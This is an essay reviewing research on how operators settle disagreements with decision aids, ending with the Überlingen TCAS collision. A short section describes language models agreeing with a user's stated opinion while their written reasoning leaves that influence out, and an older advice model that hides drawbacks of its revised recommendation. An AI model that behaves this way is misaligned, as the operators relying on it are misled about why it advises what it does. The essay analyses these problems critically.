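Fire chiefs are hard to recruit for experiments, so Grover and colleagues built a similar program, iPass, that helps students plan a graduate degree. A plan had to include the right number of credits, three courses in a specialisation and a suitable committee, and meet other requirements. Each of the 56 participants made two plans, with 20 minutes for each.

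The first group could only check whether a finished plan was valid. The second could also ask which step broke a rule, and the third could instead ask the program to complete the plan and explain its suggestions. The fourth group had all of these tools and was the only one significantly faster than the first.

Students hardly used the explanations, averaging 0.14 uses per person in the group with suggestions alone and 0.91 in the group with all the features. In their written comments, they preferred the tool that pointed out specific errors to the one that suggested courses, although this preference wasn't statistically significant. The group with error messages but no suggestions seemed to speed up more between the first plan and the second than the group with suggestions alone. Grover and colleagues think that students learned the rules from the error messages.

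The experiment is a weak test of model reconciliation. To keep the program fast, Grover and colleagues used plan patches and assumed that students knew none of the rules, so the explanations weren't aimed at any particular student's mistakes. The students also had a document that set out the rules, so they could look up an answer without asking the program. Few of them had a rival plan they were determined to defend, so they may have had little reason to ask for an explanation.

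Prior beliefs may have mattered, though. Among students who received only suggestions, those who had previously filed a real degree plan were slower than those who hadn't. The rules in iPass differed considerably from the university's, and Grover and colleagues suggest that the experienced students spent time on plans that seemed valid to them but broke iPass's rules. If so, a correction aimed at their own beliefs might have helped these students in particular.

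### When the aid's model is the faulty one

These methods normally treat the program's plan as the standard. That was correct by definition in iPass, because the program's rules were the rules of the exercise. At a plant or a bedside, the program's model may be wrong when it differs from the operator's.

The ratings of TraumAID allow a rough estimate of how often a critic based on it would compare sound care with a faulty plan. If unacceptable care by the physician (14 of 97 cases) and an unacceptable plan from the program (4 of 97) occurred independently, exactly one of them would be unacceptable in about 17 of the 97 cases. In about one in five of those, the program's plan would be the unacceptable one.

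The definition of model reconciliation doesn't prevent this, because it requires a correction to make the recommended plan look best but doesn't require it to be true. Suppose the rule about lowering the pressure was only meant for an old type of clamp that the plant no longer uses. Without that rule, the clamp takes four hours and the bypass nine, so the operator was right, but the aid would still give the same explanation.

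An explanation like this is still useful because it shows the operator what to check. The case for the bypass depends entirely on the pressure rule, which someone can look up in the clamp's instructions. A longer explanation would include the same false rule among three other points.

RADAR lets the user reject a correction. In one example, the program's plan has the commander alert the fire chief at each station before sending large engines or rescuers. The commander doesn't see why and asks for an explanation. RADAR reports two differences between its model and the commander's, one about alerting the chief before sending rescuers and the other about doing so before sending engines. The commander accepts the first and rejects the second. RADAR then produces a new plan based on both answers. When the commander asks for an explanation of this plan, RADAR has none to give because the two models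 no longer differ on anything that affects it.

The program gives no explanation because it and the commander now agree, but the engines may still not arrive. If the fire chief does have to approve them, the commander has removed a correct rule from the model, so the new plan will fail.

An aid could reduce this risk by distinguishing objections about facts from objections about goals. If an operator says "we no longer use those clamps," someone can check that claim. "I don't want anyone working near that joint" is a requirement, and the aid can only report the drawbacks of meeting it.

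### Changing the advice after an objection

Pautler and Quilici (1998) noted in *A Computational Model Of Recognizing and Revising Inappropriate Advice* that most earlier models of advice-giving treated an objection as the user's mistake. The adviser might try another example or correct a false belief, but it kept the same recommendation. Pautler and Quilici designed a model of an adviser that changes its recommendation when the objection reveals a goal it had missed.

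Their example is someone who asks how to remove a computer file. The four options are to delete it immediately, delete it after a confirmation question, move it to a temporary folder, or move it to a floppy disk. The adviser starts with weights for how much a typical user is assumed to care about each goal: 10 for avoiding accidental deletion, 8 for being able to recover the file, and 0 for both avoiding questions and getting the file off the machine.

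Each option is scored on how well it serves these goals, minus half its penalties for being slow or complicated and for needing preparation, such as finding a disk. Deletion after confirmation rates 9 for avoiding accidents and −1 for recovery, which gives 10 × 9 + 8 × (−1) = 82. Dividing by the number of goals, four, gives 20.5, and subtracting 7 for speed and complexity leaves 13.5. This is the highest score, so the adviser suggests this option first.

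The user then replies that they don't want to answer questions. The adviser raises the weight of that goal from zero to the maximum, 10. Confirmation has a rating of −10 for that goal, so its score falls to −11.5, and the temporary folder becomes the best option. When the user adds that they want the file off the machine, the floppy disk scores highest. These scores are recalculated from the paper's ratings and differ slightly from its rounded figures for the first row.

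| What the user has said so far | Delete immediately | Confirm, then delete | Temporary folder | Floppy disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −45 | 13.5 | 0.5 | −12 |
| "No questions" | −20 | −11.5 | 25.5 | 13 |
| "No questions" and "off the machine" | 5 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 38 |

The ratings of the options stayed the same throughout. The recommendation changed twice solely because the adviser's estimate of the user's goals changed.

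Raising a goal's weight to the maximum is crude. A user who finds questions mildly annoying gets the same new weight as one who can't answer them because a script is deleting the files overnight. Pautler and Quilici accept this because the user can object again, and a stronger or weaker phrase would produce a different weight. They left open what the starting weights should be and had not yet tested the model's predictions in experiments.

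Their rule for explaining the new advice is harder to accept. To avoid confusing the user, the adviser leaves out any point against its new recommendation. When it recommends the temporary folder, it mentions that the user can recover the file but omits that this option doesn't prevent accidental removal, needs free space, and is slower and more complicated than confirmation. The omission does little harm when only a single file is at stake. An operator who asked an aid to revise a repair plan would especially need to know the points against the revision, since it may have solved the stated problem by creating another.

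The operator might object to anyone working at the leaking joint while the pipe is hot. A revised plan could delay the repair until the pipe cools, but the tank would lose water for several more hours. The aid should show that loss beside the new plan so the operator can decide whether waiting is worth the lost water.

### When a critic misreads the goal

The user may not be able to tell when a critic has misread the goal, whereas an adviser that assumes the wrong goal produces a recommendation that the user can see and object to.

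A program that infers the wrong goal may produce an unnecessary comment. Suppose an operator opens the tank's drain to take a water sample, and the program infers that the purpose is to lower the level. It displays a comment that the level is already falling, which would be a valid objection to lowering the level but is irrelevant to taking a sample. An operator who gets many such comments will probably stop reading them, as clinicians seem to have done with drug-allergy alerts.

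The other possible result is that the critic misses a real error. If the operator misread a gauge and meant to lower the level, but the critic inferred that the operator was taking a routine sample, it would find nothing wrong. A critic such as TraumaTIQ, which interprets orders partly by what it expects a physician to be doing, may be prone to this. It can infer correct reasoning from a correct order when the physician ordered the right test for the wrong reason and will misuse the result.

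Asking the operator about every goal would prevent both errors but would take attention away from the patient or the plant, which TraumaTIQ was designed to avoid. It would be less distracting for the critic to state the inferred goal whenever it comments: "If you are opening the drain to lower the level, note that it is already falling." An operator with a different goal can see at once that the comment doesn't apply. To reduce the errors in which it wrongly stays silent, the critic could ask about the goal only when an action has two likely purposes and one of them would be dangerous.

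A program may need to know more than the operator's main goal. In RADAR the fire chief selects the goal from a list, and in iPass every student was planning a degree, so neither program had to guess it. Yet students in the two iPass groups with access to suggestions asked for them about four times on average, and then deleted and added many courses. Grover and colleagues concluded that the planner had missed preferences that nobody had entered. Students who had all the tools tended to ask for more personalized suggestions, apparently because they no longer had to worry about whether the plan was valid.

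## Which explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

An explanation helps settle a disagreement if it raises acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. Suppose the aid at the coolant tank gives reasons for its advice to "run on". If those reasons persuade as many operators when the tank is leaking (and the advice is wrong) as when the sensor is broken (and the advice is right), they have made the aid more persuasive without helping operators tell right advice from wrong.

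### Measuring the difference

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use two measures in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Agreement with correct advice is the share of right recommendations that people follow. Error recovery is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject in favour of the right answer. Rejecting wrong advice is enough when a question has only two possible answers, but when there are more, a person can reject the advice and still choose a wrong answer. For example, if someone has left a drain open, an operator who rejects the aid's diagnosis of "faulty sensor" but settles on "leak" has not recovered from the aid's error.

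If the aid is right with probability r, agreement is A and recovery is R, then

joint accuracy = rA + (1 − r)R

The benchmark for an operator and an aid working together is the accuracy of whichever does better alone. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

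Joint accuracy can also improve just because people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. If an aid is right 70% of the time and people accept ten percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. Experimenters therefore need to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

Recording people's answers before they see the advice also helps, because agreement includes cases in which the person already had the right answer and there was no dispute. The relevant figures for disputes are how often people who were initially wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice.

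### Planting errors in the aid's reasoning

These measures show whether people catch errors, but not which kinds they catch. To find out, a tester can use a simulator to plant errors at each stage of the aid's reasoning, in cases where the right answer is known.

| Stage | Planted error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The aid treats a seven-hour-old entry, "no maintenance", as current | The age of the entry |
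| Diagnosis | The aid counts two sensor failures from before the sensor was replaced | The replacement date |
| Goal | The aid counts a failed joint as 4 days' lost production instead of 40 | The stated objective |
| Procedure | The plan uses a pump that the crew has taken apart | The list of preconditions |

For each case, the tester prepares one sound version of the aid's output and several faulty ones. Each faulty version contains a single error, and everything after it follows logically, so there is only one mistake to find. Each operator sees a case once, in a sound or a faulty version, with or without the explanation under test. Most of the advice should be sound, because operators who see an error in half the cases will learn to reject everything. A few errors should leave the recommendation right, to test whether operators reject good advice because of a minor mistake.

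The tester should also ask the operator where the aid went wrong. An operator who rejects the faulty plan but blames the level sensor instead of the dismantled pump has made the right decision by luck, without finding the error.

Many experiments use questions that a real AI got wrong, as Cohen and colleagues did, instead of planting errors. The mistakes are then genuine, but questions an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, so a low recovery rate may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Planting errors avoids this problem because the same case can be shown with right and wrong advice. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than an AI's own errors, which often come with a fluent justification, so a good test would include both.

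For each version of the explanation, such a test needs about 385 decisions where the advice is wrong to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 40% to 50%. It needs more if each person makes several of these decisions. This assumes all errors are analyzed together, and comparing the four stages would take about four times as many decisions.

### When reasons persuade, and whether they should

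*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of when reasons change a person's mind. It separates disagreements caused by attention differences, where the aid has detected something the person missed, from those caused by comprehension differences, where both have the same facts but weigh them differently.

The model has two possible signs of trouble. One reveals the true state and the other is noise, and nobody knows for certain which is which. Each party may overlook a sign that is present but never reports one that is absent. Each acts on the sign it thinks matters.

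In the reverse of the tank dispute, the aid diagnoses a leak and the operator doesn't. The signs are a sump alarm and a damp wall, and the operator thinks the alarm is the one that matters. If the alarm is sounding and the operator hasn't noticed, the aid only has to point it out, because the tank is then leaking by the operator's own standard. In the model, this persuades every operator, however skilled.

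Now suppose that the alarm is silent, the wall is damp, and the aid relies on the wall. Pointing to the wall tells the operator nothing new about the tank. The operator should give way only if the aid is likely enough to be the better judge of which sign matters. In the simplest case, where the two signs are equally common and neither party has overlooked anything, the odds that the aid is right are

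[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

where q is the aid's probability of picking the right sign and p is the operator's. If q is two-thirds and p is three-quarters, the odds are 2 to 3. The aid is 40% likely to be right, and the operator should stay put.

When an aid gives no reasons, the operator has to guess whether a disagreement comes from a difference in attention or in comprehension. Suppose a leak is 80% likely after an attention difference and 40% likely after a comprehension difference, and that 60% of disagreements are attention differences. The overall probability of a leak is then .6 × .8 + .4 × .4 = 64%, so a rational operator accepts every recommendation given without reasons, including those they would reject if they knew the reasons. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect.

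| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 100% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 100% | 33% |
| Operator's final accuracy | 64% | 72% |

When the aid shows its reasons, operators accept right advice somewhat less often and wrong advice much less often, so the explanations help them tell the two apart. A manager who counted only how often operators followed the aid would conclude that the explanations had failed. Advice without reasons is most persuasive to inattentive people, who have good grounds to suspect that they missed something.

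An aid's reasons can matter even when its diagnosis matches the operator's. Suppose both diagnoses are "no leak", but the aid detected the sump alarm and classified it as irrelevant. An operator who had missed the alarm, and is confident that it matters, would change the diagnosis after seeing the aid's reasons. A display that showed only "no leak" would reinforce the operator's mistake.

Li and colleagues also describe when hiding an aid's reasons improves decisions. People who worry about looking less competent than a machine may reject good advice to protect their reputation. Hiding the reasons makes deferring less embarrassing, because the aid might simply have noticed something they hadn't. It can also prompt people to collect more evidence. But hiding reasons makes advice less persuasive if the parties' typical error is a false alarm rather than an oversight.

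The model generously assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but some field evidence fits it. Li and colleagues cite research in which radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is spotting a nodule, than for breast imaging, where the main difficulty is interpreting what everyone can see. The two specialties differ in other ways too. Still, the distinction suggests that it would be sensible for an aid, when giving its reasons, to list observations the operator may not have separately from its weighting of facts they both have.

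### Fuller reasons and knowledge of the method

More detailed reasons can simply make people more trusting. In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) watched eight clinicians diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. The clinicians were general practitioners and a nurse practitioner, none of them balance specialists. Each used one of two versions of a prototype aid.

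In an exploratory, largely qualitative study, eight people each used one of two versions of a diagnostic aid. A fuller account of the facts behind a diagnosis raised trust but also led to over-reliance. Participants who got the less detailed version questioned the system's reliability and relied too much on themselves. The level of confidence the aid displayed had only a slight effect. The fuller explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept advice without helping them tell good advice from bad, but a study of this size and design can only suggest such an effect.

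The clinicians' own requests are more informative. Clinicians wanted help interpreting the confidence figure, a way to check that the disorder fitted the patient, the chain of reasoning, and help comparing rival diagnoses. Most of these would let them test the advice, whereas a longer list of supporting facts mostly encourages agreement.

Teaching people how an aid works in general, before any dispute, may help more than explaining each piece of advice. *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) describes a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk that tested this. A person and an expert system solved problems together, and neither had all the data. Some participants learned about inference networks, the method the system used, from a diagram and a simple worked example, while others learned nothing about it.

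Participants who knew the system's method performed better, whether or not they solved problems the same way. Among those participants, person-system pairs whose methods differed did better than pairs whose methods matched. This suggests that different methods are an advantage if the person understands the difference. The participants weren't experts, though, and the task was simple enough to learn in a short session. The outcome was also joint performance, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from catching the system's errors and how much from giving it better data.

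Tolcott and colleagues tested eight US Air Force targeting specialists, who had to work out why a simulated aid had ranked enemy airbases as it did. All of them heard how the aid worked, and half also got a one-page summary of its steps. Those with the summary correctly identified 111 of 172 factors, compared with 96 of 172 for the others. Individual scores ranged from 17 to 37 out of 43, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

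The aid had a fault that nobody had planted. Whenever a base had only one or two aircraft in the open, the program gave a high priority to attacking them, which made no sense. The researchers noticed this only after scoring, so they had counted sensible answers about those aircraft as errors. They reported the results with and without those answers. A user can do well on a test of reproducing an aid's reasoning and badly on a test of seeing where it is wrong, or the reverse.

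The specialists tended to work out their own targets first, compare them with the aid's list, and ask about the differences. Tolcott and colleagues therefore recommended displays that show the user's choice beside the aid's at several levels of detail. The contrastive programs of later decades do much the same.

### The same kind of explanation in two tasks

Cohen and colleagues compared several forms of support. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

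People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. Those at the lowest confidence level adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those at the highest 36%. Whether that is good depends on whether their confidence was justified.

Two larger studies gave each participant ten hard questions and an AI that was right on six of them. One used the visual puzzles, with 100 students in five groups. The other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with 80 students in four groups. The table shows the groups for which Cohen and colleagues report both rates, with joint accuracy calculated from the formula above.

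| Task and form of support | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
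| LSAT: probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations pass the test easily. Compared with the bare answer, they raised agreement by 27 points and recovery by 20. That group was also the only one to do better than the AI's own 60%. There was no unaided group for these questions, so the comparison with people working alone is missing. (The paper also reports an identical test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, which is probably a copying error in one of them.)

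On the puzzles, recovery was lowest with the model's explanations despite high agreement, though the differences between forms of support weren't statistically significant. Unaided students scored only 24.6%, so results with support depended almost entirely on the AI's answer.

The contrast may arise because an LSAT question and its explanation are both made of words, so a reader can check whether each sentence of the explanation follows from the passage. To check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, a reader has to translate it back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason but can't isolate it, because the two studies also used different AI models. On the LSAT questions, the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would make those probabilities a poor guide whatever the type of task. Each group's recovery rate is also based on 20 students and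 four wrong answers, so a particularly clumsy explanation of one of those answers would have raised the rate noticeably.

### Evidence next to the explanation

People can check an explanation against the case only if they have the case material at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check with an AI that was right about half of them. Every participant could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A third received no explanation, only the verdict and a certainty percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

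| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how much people relied on the advice. People shown verdict explanations accepted slightly more advice, both right and wrong, and those shown uncertainty explanations accepted slightly less. All three groups were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.

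Much of the benefit probably came from the documents. Participants named them as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people clicked far less often. Participants without an explanation opened all the documents more often (83%) than those with one (55% and 57%), so an explanation may partly replace the checking it should encourage. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the documents less.

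But every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Because "do more research" is not a final answer, we also don't know how many participants who distrusted a wrong verdict would have reached the right one. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants then took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. An operator could similarly trust a precise-looking number from a bad sensor.

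At first, participants in the pilot sessions had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true. They read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers had to change the question and add a five-minute limit to get participants to consider its advice. People may not want an explanation when they have the raw evidence and enough time.

### Showing that the aid's parts disagree

An aid can also reveal its inner workings without giving reasons. Many aids combine several kinds of data, and their components may disagree. At the tank, one component might analyse the trend in the level and return "leak", while another might analyse the maintenance records and return "faulty sensor", and the combined advice would be "faulty sensor". An operator would presumably want to know that the components disagreed.

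Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications, an asking price and an AI's overall verdict. Half the participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some participants in each half got written explanations. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them, both when the two partial verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

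| Partial verdicts | Right advice accepted: hidden, then shown | Wrong advice rejected: hidden, then shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70.8%, 80.0% | 37.5%, 25.0% |
| Disagree | 68.8%, 69.4% | 46.2%, 46.7% |

Seeing that two verdicts from the same language model agreed made participants accept more advice, both right and wrong, and the increase was larger for wrong advice. They apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts could share the model's mistakes. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed had no effect.

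Across all listings, showing the partial verdicts raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 points and of wrong advice by 6.1, so the display fails the test. Accuracy still rose by about 2 points because three-quarters of the advice was right, though the gain was not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to an aid that was right less than 55% of the time, the display would make them less accurate.

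Written explanations did somewhat better. They raised acceptance of right advice by 4.7 percentage points and of wrong advice by 2.3, but the difference between those two effects could be due to chance. Even the group that got everything was right only 66.9% of the time, while accepting all the advice would have made them right 75% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues point out that both kinds of display described how the AI reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. That would explain much of the pattern. It fits less well with Lehner and Zirk's finding that knowing the system's method helped, but their participants had data the system lacked and could use their knowledge of its method to decide what mattered.

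The experiment deliberately used disagreements that didn't predict errors, so it can't show that people would ignore ones that did. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't have discovered a link between disagreement and errors even if there had been one. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone looked at the partial verdicts. If an aid's components disagree more often when its advice is wrong, the aid should show the operator figures for this, because an operator who sees only the conflict has to guess what it means. For example, it could display "when these two conflict, the advice has been right in 55% of past cases, against 85% otherwise".

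### Aids that argue both sides

If one-sided reasons mostly persuade, an aid could instead give the evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one. Warren and colleagues describe this proposal, which is known as evaluative AI. At the tank, the aid would list the evidence for a leak and the evidence for a faulty sensor, and the operator would weigh them.

This removes the verdict that people tend to rely on, but it also discards information, because the aid's overall judgement may be better than the operator's. Two columns of similar length can also make a weak case look as good as a strong one, unless the display indicates how much each item should count. Wolf and colleagues tried a diagnostic display with some of these features with anaesthetic teams, but their simulation couldn't show an effect on accuracy.

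A second adviser may not help people tell right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite a trial in which a dissenting second opinion reduced reliance on an AI whether or not the AI was right. If an aid is right 70% of the time and dissent lowers acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 percentage points, the operator's accuracy falls by 4 points.

Deliberation looks more promising. In another trial that Mishra and colleagues cite, people gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision, then discussed with the system the aspects where they and the system disagreed. They relied on the system more appropriately than people who received conventional explanations. This resembles looking for the point of divergence on the decision ladder, because the discussion concerns the particular conclusion in dispute rather than the whole plan. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came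 from the discussion and how much from having to state an opinion on every aspect first.

A fair trial of an aid that argues both sides would give every group the same facts. One group would see them as an argument for the aid's verdict, another as a case for each side, and a third as a case for each side followed by the verdict. Researchers would plant errors in the aid's advice to test whether seeing the opposing case helps people reject bad advice or only makes them hesitate.

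### Reasons that leave out the real cause

These experiments all examine what people do with an explanation. Language models add a further problem because their explanations may not describe what produced the advice. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer, and that a fluent rationale may still increase acceptance.

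A model generates its reasons the same way it generates the rest of its text, and that process doesn't ensure that the reasons include everything that affected the recommendation. Suppose an operator writes, "I'm fairly sure it's a leak. What should I do?" Language models have some tendency to agree with their users, so the first sentence may make the model more likely to recommend a shutdown. The stated reasons will probably mention the smooth fall in the level and leave out the operator's opinion. If the operator then treats the answer as independent support, they have counted their own view twice.

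The problem predates language models. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes MYCIN, a 1970s program for infectious diseases that answered "why?" and "how?" by translating the rules it was using into English. Long chains of rules were hard to read, so later researchers built a program called REX that constructed its explanation separately from its reasoning. They reasoned that people explaining a solution leave out some steps and sometimes add arguments they didn't use to find it. REX's explanations were meant to be easier to follow, but they were less closely connected to what the system had done.

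Operators' explanations of their own judgements can also be unreliable. Lehner and Adelman (1990), in *Behavioural decision theory and it's implication for knowledge engineering*, report that psychologists long regarded such accounts as unreliable, though later work found them much more accurate when people think aloud while solving the problem. Notes an operator makes during the event are therefore better than a justification written afterwards for comparing the operator's reasoning with the aid's.

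A user can check whether a stated reason is true and whether the advice depends on it. Truth usually matters more for resolving the immediate disagreement. If the model recommends continuing operation because "this sensor has failed twice this year", someone can check the maintenance log. Two recent failures are evidence of a faulty sensor whether or not they influenced the model. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend interfaces that keep links to the evidence and let users correct a premise.

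Knowing whether the advice depends on the stated reason helps the operator decide how far to trust the model next time and find influences missing from its explanation. Lacave and Díez thought that any explanation tool should be able to show what the system would have concluded from different data. The operator can check this by hand, either by denying a stated reason or by changing something missing from the explanation, which should not change the recommendation.

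For instance, the operator could test the effect of their own opinion by asking the model the question in fresh sessions, ten times with the opinion included and ten times without it. If the model recommends a shutdown nine times with the opinion and twice without, the opinion strongly affects the recommendation, whatever reasons the model gives. A single repeat isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

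Removing a piece of evidence to see whether the model's answer changes can miss an influence when two pieces are each sufficient for that answer. If the sensor's record and a recent electrical fault would each lead the model to answer "faulty sensor", removing only one changes nothing, and the operator might wrongly conclude that neither affected the answer. Removing both would show that they did.

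## Deciding when time runs out or the dispute stays open

Operators sometimes have to act before they can settle a dispute. At the coolant tank, the sump alarm might take five minutes when the operator has only two, or a test result might fit both diagnoses. The operator then has five main choices.

| Choice | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the operator | Evidence the aid lacks, or a better record in similar cases | The operator is defending a first impression |
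| Follow the aid | A better record in similar cases, and no sign of a missing input | The fault is of a kind absent from the aid's training data |
| Take an action that is safe under both diagnoses | Such an action exists, and the equipment for it works | The real cause is something else |
| Buy time | Waiting does little harm, and new evidence will arrive before the deadline | The fault worsens faster than expected |
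| Ask for another opinion | A person or system that can judge independently | The new adviser relies on the same faulty reading |

If the plant keeps running while the operator thinks, the operator is in effect following the aid's advice to keep it running. An operator who decides to take more time should therefore set a deadline and a default, such as "if we know no more by 11:00, we shut down".

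### Why the likelier diagnosis need not decide the action

Suppose again that the aid estimates the probability of a leak at 20% and the operator estimates it at 70%. Besides keeping the plant running or shutting it down, the operator could reduce power, top up the tank and send a technician to check the sensor. The table gives the loss from each action in days of production.

| Action | Loss if the tank is leaking | Loss if the sensor is faulty | Expected loss, aid's estimate | Expected loss, operator's estimate |
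|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Shut down | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reduce power, top up and check | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Continuing to run is the worst action even by the aid's estimate, although that estimate makes a faulty sensor four times as likely as a leak. A one-in-five chance of losing 20 days is an average loss of four days, which is worse than a certain loss of two.

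The third action loses half a day, plus two more days if the technician finds a leak. If p is the probability of a leak, the expected loss is 0.5 + 2p days. That is less than the loss from running on if p is above about 3%, and less than the loss from shutting down if p is below 75%. The operator and the aid can therefore agree on this action while still disagreeing about the diagnosis.

The result depends on the fallback being nearly as safe as it looks. If a leaking joint had a 5% chance of bursting during the check, and a burst added 20 days to the loss, the 2.5 in the table would become 3.5. By the operator's estimate, the expected loss would then rise to 2.6 days, and shutting down would again be better. The fallback might also be dangerous under a diagnosis that nobody has listed. For example, topping up the tank makes things worse if water from a broken pipe is reaching electrical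 equipment.

### Conflicts that need a rule in advance

Comparing losses takes time too, and an operator may have only seconds. In other cases, several people have to coordinate their actions. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road will pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. If they choose separately, two sensible decisions can cause a crash. They need a rule that both know, and which side it specifies matters less.

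A fixed rule also eases the double bind that Woods described, because an operator who follows it doesn't have to defend a personal judgement afterwards. Whoever wrote the rule is then responsible for the cases where it leads to the wrong action. The rule needn't favour the aid. A plant could require the operator to shut down whenever the level is below one metre, whatever the aid recommends.

### Überlingen, 2002

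On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that first warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. When two converging aircraft both have TCAS, the systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

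German investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend as TCAS announces "climb" | TCAS announces "descend", and the pilot obeys about two seconds later |
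| 33 | The copilot points out the TCAS instruction, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster, and the copilot points this out | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

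The controller and TCAS both detected that the aircraft were on a collision course and gave instructions to keep them apart. Only the procedures differed, and either could have worked. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. But the Boeing was descending on its own TCAS instruction, which the controller didn't know about.

When the controller repeated his order, the Tupolev's crew took it as confirmation, although he had learned nothing new since first giving it. He also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was on their left. The copilot who twice mentioned the TCAS instruction had no assigned duties on that flight, and the two pilots at the controls never discussed the contradiction. The BFU thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

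Climbing would have taken the Tupolev safely above the Boeing whether the Boeing stayed level or descended, while descending was safe only if the Boeing stayed level. To work this out, the crew would have had to remember that TCAS instructions are complementary and reason through the consequences within 36 seconds. A clear rule would have made this reasoning unnecessary.

The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid for when the crew had no contact with a controller. The BFU found that the international regulations, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had received TCAS training, but not in a simulator, because the simulators lacked the equipment.

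Other safeguards were missing besides a better rule. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Because of maintenance, his screen lacked a warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by telephone. The Zurich controller ordered the descent at least a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft.

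### Today's rule, and how often pilots follow it

Pilots must now obey a collision-avoidance instruction immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) by BAZL, Switzerland's civil aviation office. In the United States, crews may decline an instruction if they believe following it would be unsafe, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

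People don't always follow a rule, even when it is clear. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to examine 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. FlightGlobal's report on the analysis said that after eight seconds, pilots were following 38% of the instructions correctly and weren't following nearly 24%, while in 33% of cases the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

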